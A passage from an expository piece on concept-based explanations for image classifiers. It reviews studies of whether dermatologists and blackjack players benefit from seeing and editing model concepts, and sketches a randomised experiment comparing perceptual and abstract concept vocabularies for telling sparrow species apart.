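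| Images | Concepts | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 2.3% | 65.9% |

"Bathroom", for example, scored 43.3%. The five main concepts in its explanation all scored lower, including "toilet" at 39.9%, "shower" at 18.8% and "bathtub" at 11.1%. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than it recognises toilets or showers, it probably isn't identifying the room from those objects, and an explanation that lists them may be wrong about how the network reached the label.

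The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts. The class scores came from networks trained to recognise those classes, whereas each concept was detected using only a weighted sum of features from a network trained on ImageNet. The CBM in Saralajew and colleagues' audit matched nearly all of CUB's species-level concept labels, so the bird figure is partly due to the simple detectors and the strict measure.

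Still, hard-to-detect concepts are a problem for the user. If the concept values are wrong more often than the label, a careful user will find many mistakes in the explanations for correct labels and may start rejecting those labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. Builders who follow this advice should also check that no concept simply names the class, since such a concept would be about as easy to learn as the class itself.

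### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts make better use of concepts than people recruited online. Twelve people trained in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten, and the experts could use sliders to adjust its 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale".

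Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders. They made 93 changes, only 14 of which changed the model's label. Experts who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. The group is too small for this difference to be meaningful.

When the experts left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model's label on 82% of photographs, although the model was right on only 70%. When they changed concepts, they agreed with its original label on 66%. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions helped the experts trust the model to the right degree. But people are more likely to change a concept when they already doubt the label, which would produce the same pattern.

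Their second study had 104 blackjack players, mostly university staff and students, in eight groups of 13. The concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's cards, so anyone could check them by looking at the table. Half of the groups had a model that chose the best move about 99% of the time. The others had one that was right about 81% of the time, because it had learned from aces and sevens with a different design.

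Players who saw concepts but couldn't change them chose the best move more often than players who saw only the model's suggestion. The rates were 91.0% and 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% and 78.1% with the other. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could change them did so.

Players' changes to the concept values generally made those values more accurate, but not the model's labels. Furby and colleagues suggest that this is because the model weighs concepts differently from people. The sliders may also be part of the cause. About two thirds of the changes were exploratory, meaning that players set an intermediate value or changed the same concept repeatedly. Such changes often aren't meant as corrections. Bogani and colleagues criticise the sliders for allowing them, since a dealer's card either is a ten or isn't.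 Their own interface allowed only "detected" and "not detected".

Furby and colleagues did not compare two vocabularies in either of their studies, and neither did Bogani and colleagues or Ramaswamy and colleagues. So the preference for perceptual concepts still lacks a direct test.

### An experiment that changes only the words

A direct test needs to use the same task, images and model accuracy for every vocabulary, and randomly assign each person to one vocabulary. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments are a good template, because all participants saw the same items and predictions and only the presentation changed.

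The task could again be to tell two similar sparrows apart. One vocabulary would have six perceptual concepts, such as "striped chest", and the other six non-physical ones, such as "timid" or "delicate". To choose the non-physical concepts, the researchers could ask about 20 people whether each of many such words fits photographs of both species, then keep the six for which the majority's answers best separate the species. If no such words separate these sparrows, the researchers could use another pair of species. Both lists would come with definitions of similar length.

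The researchers can simulate the model instead of training one, as Müller did with her railway AI so that she could control exactly how the explanations differed. For each photograph, the panel's majority answer counts as the true value of a concept, and every value points to one species or the other. The researchers choose photographs for which, in both vocabularies, four concepts favour the correct species and two favour the other. If they make two of those four values wrong, four concepts favour the other species and the label is wrong. Both vocabularies then have the same labels and the same number of wrong concepts.

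Each person would see 20 photographs, six of them with a wrong label. On four of the 14 with a correct label, one concept would be wrong without affecting the label, to test whether people reject correct labels because of a minor mistake. Because the researchers set the values by hand, they can show the same photograph with a correct label to some people and a wrong one to others. Errors then won't appear only on difficult photographs, as they may when a real model makes the mistakes.

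Because Bogani and colleagues' studies included extra teaching, a test of the explanations should use four groups. Two would get the perceptual list and two the abstract list, with instructions on which species each word suggests. Everyone would see the model's label, but only one group for each list would also see the model's concept values. Comparing the two groups with the same list would show what the explanation adds to the list.

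Everyone would also have to mark all six concepts as present, absent or "cannot tell" on every photograph before judging the label, so no one could skip the checking. Based on Ramaswamy and colleagues' timings for eight concepts, the marking should take about six minutes in total. The drawback is that the experiment would measure how well people check when they have to, but not whether they would choose to check at work.

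The main outcome would be the share of wrong labels a person rejects minus the share of correct labels they reject. Someone who rejects 4 of the 6 wrong labels and 3 of the 14 correct ones scores 66.7 − 21.4, or about 45 points. Someone who rejects everything scores 0. The table shows invented averages for the four groups.

| Vocabulary | Concept values hidden | Concept values shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
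| Perceptual | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Abstract | 30 | 35 | 5 |

In this example, the perceptual explanations help by 15 points more than the abstract ones. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment needs about 125 people per group, or 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference, it needs more than 1,100 people in all.

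The answers about individual concepts would help explain the result. If people catch more errors with perceptual words and also correctly mark which concepts are wrong, they are probably using the explanation as intended. If they mark "striped chest" correctly but still accept the label, they are having trouble linking the concept to the species, and better words alone won't fix that. If both gains are close to zero, choosing perceptual concepts may matter less than getting people to look at the bird.

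This design can't test superordinate categories, because "animal" and "songbird" are true of both sparrows. To test them, the researchers would need classes from different groups, such as sparrows and small shorebirds, and a separate comparison between "songbird" and the shape of the beak.
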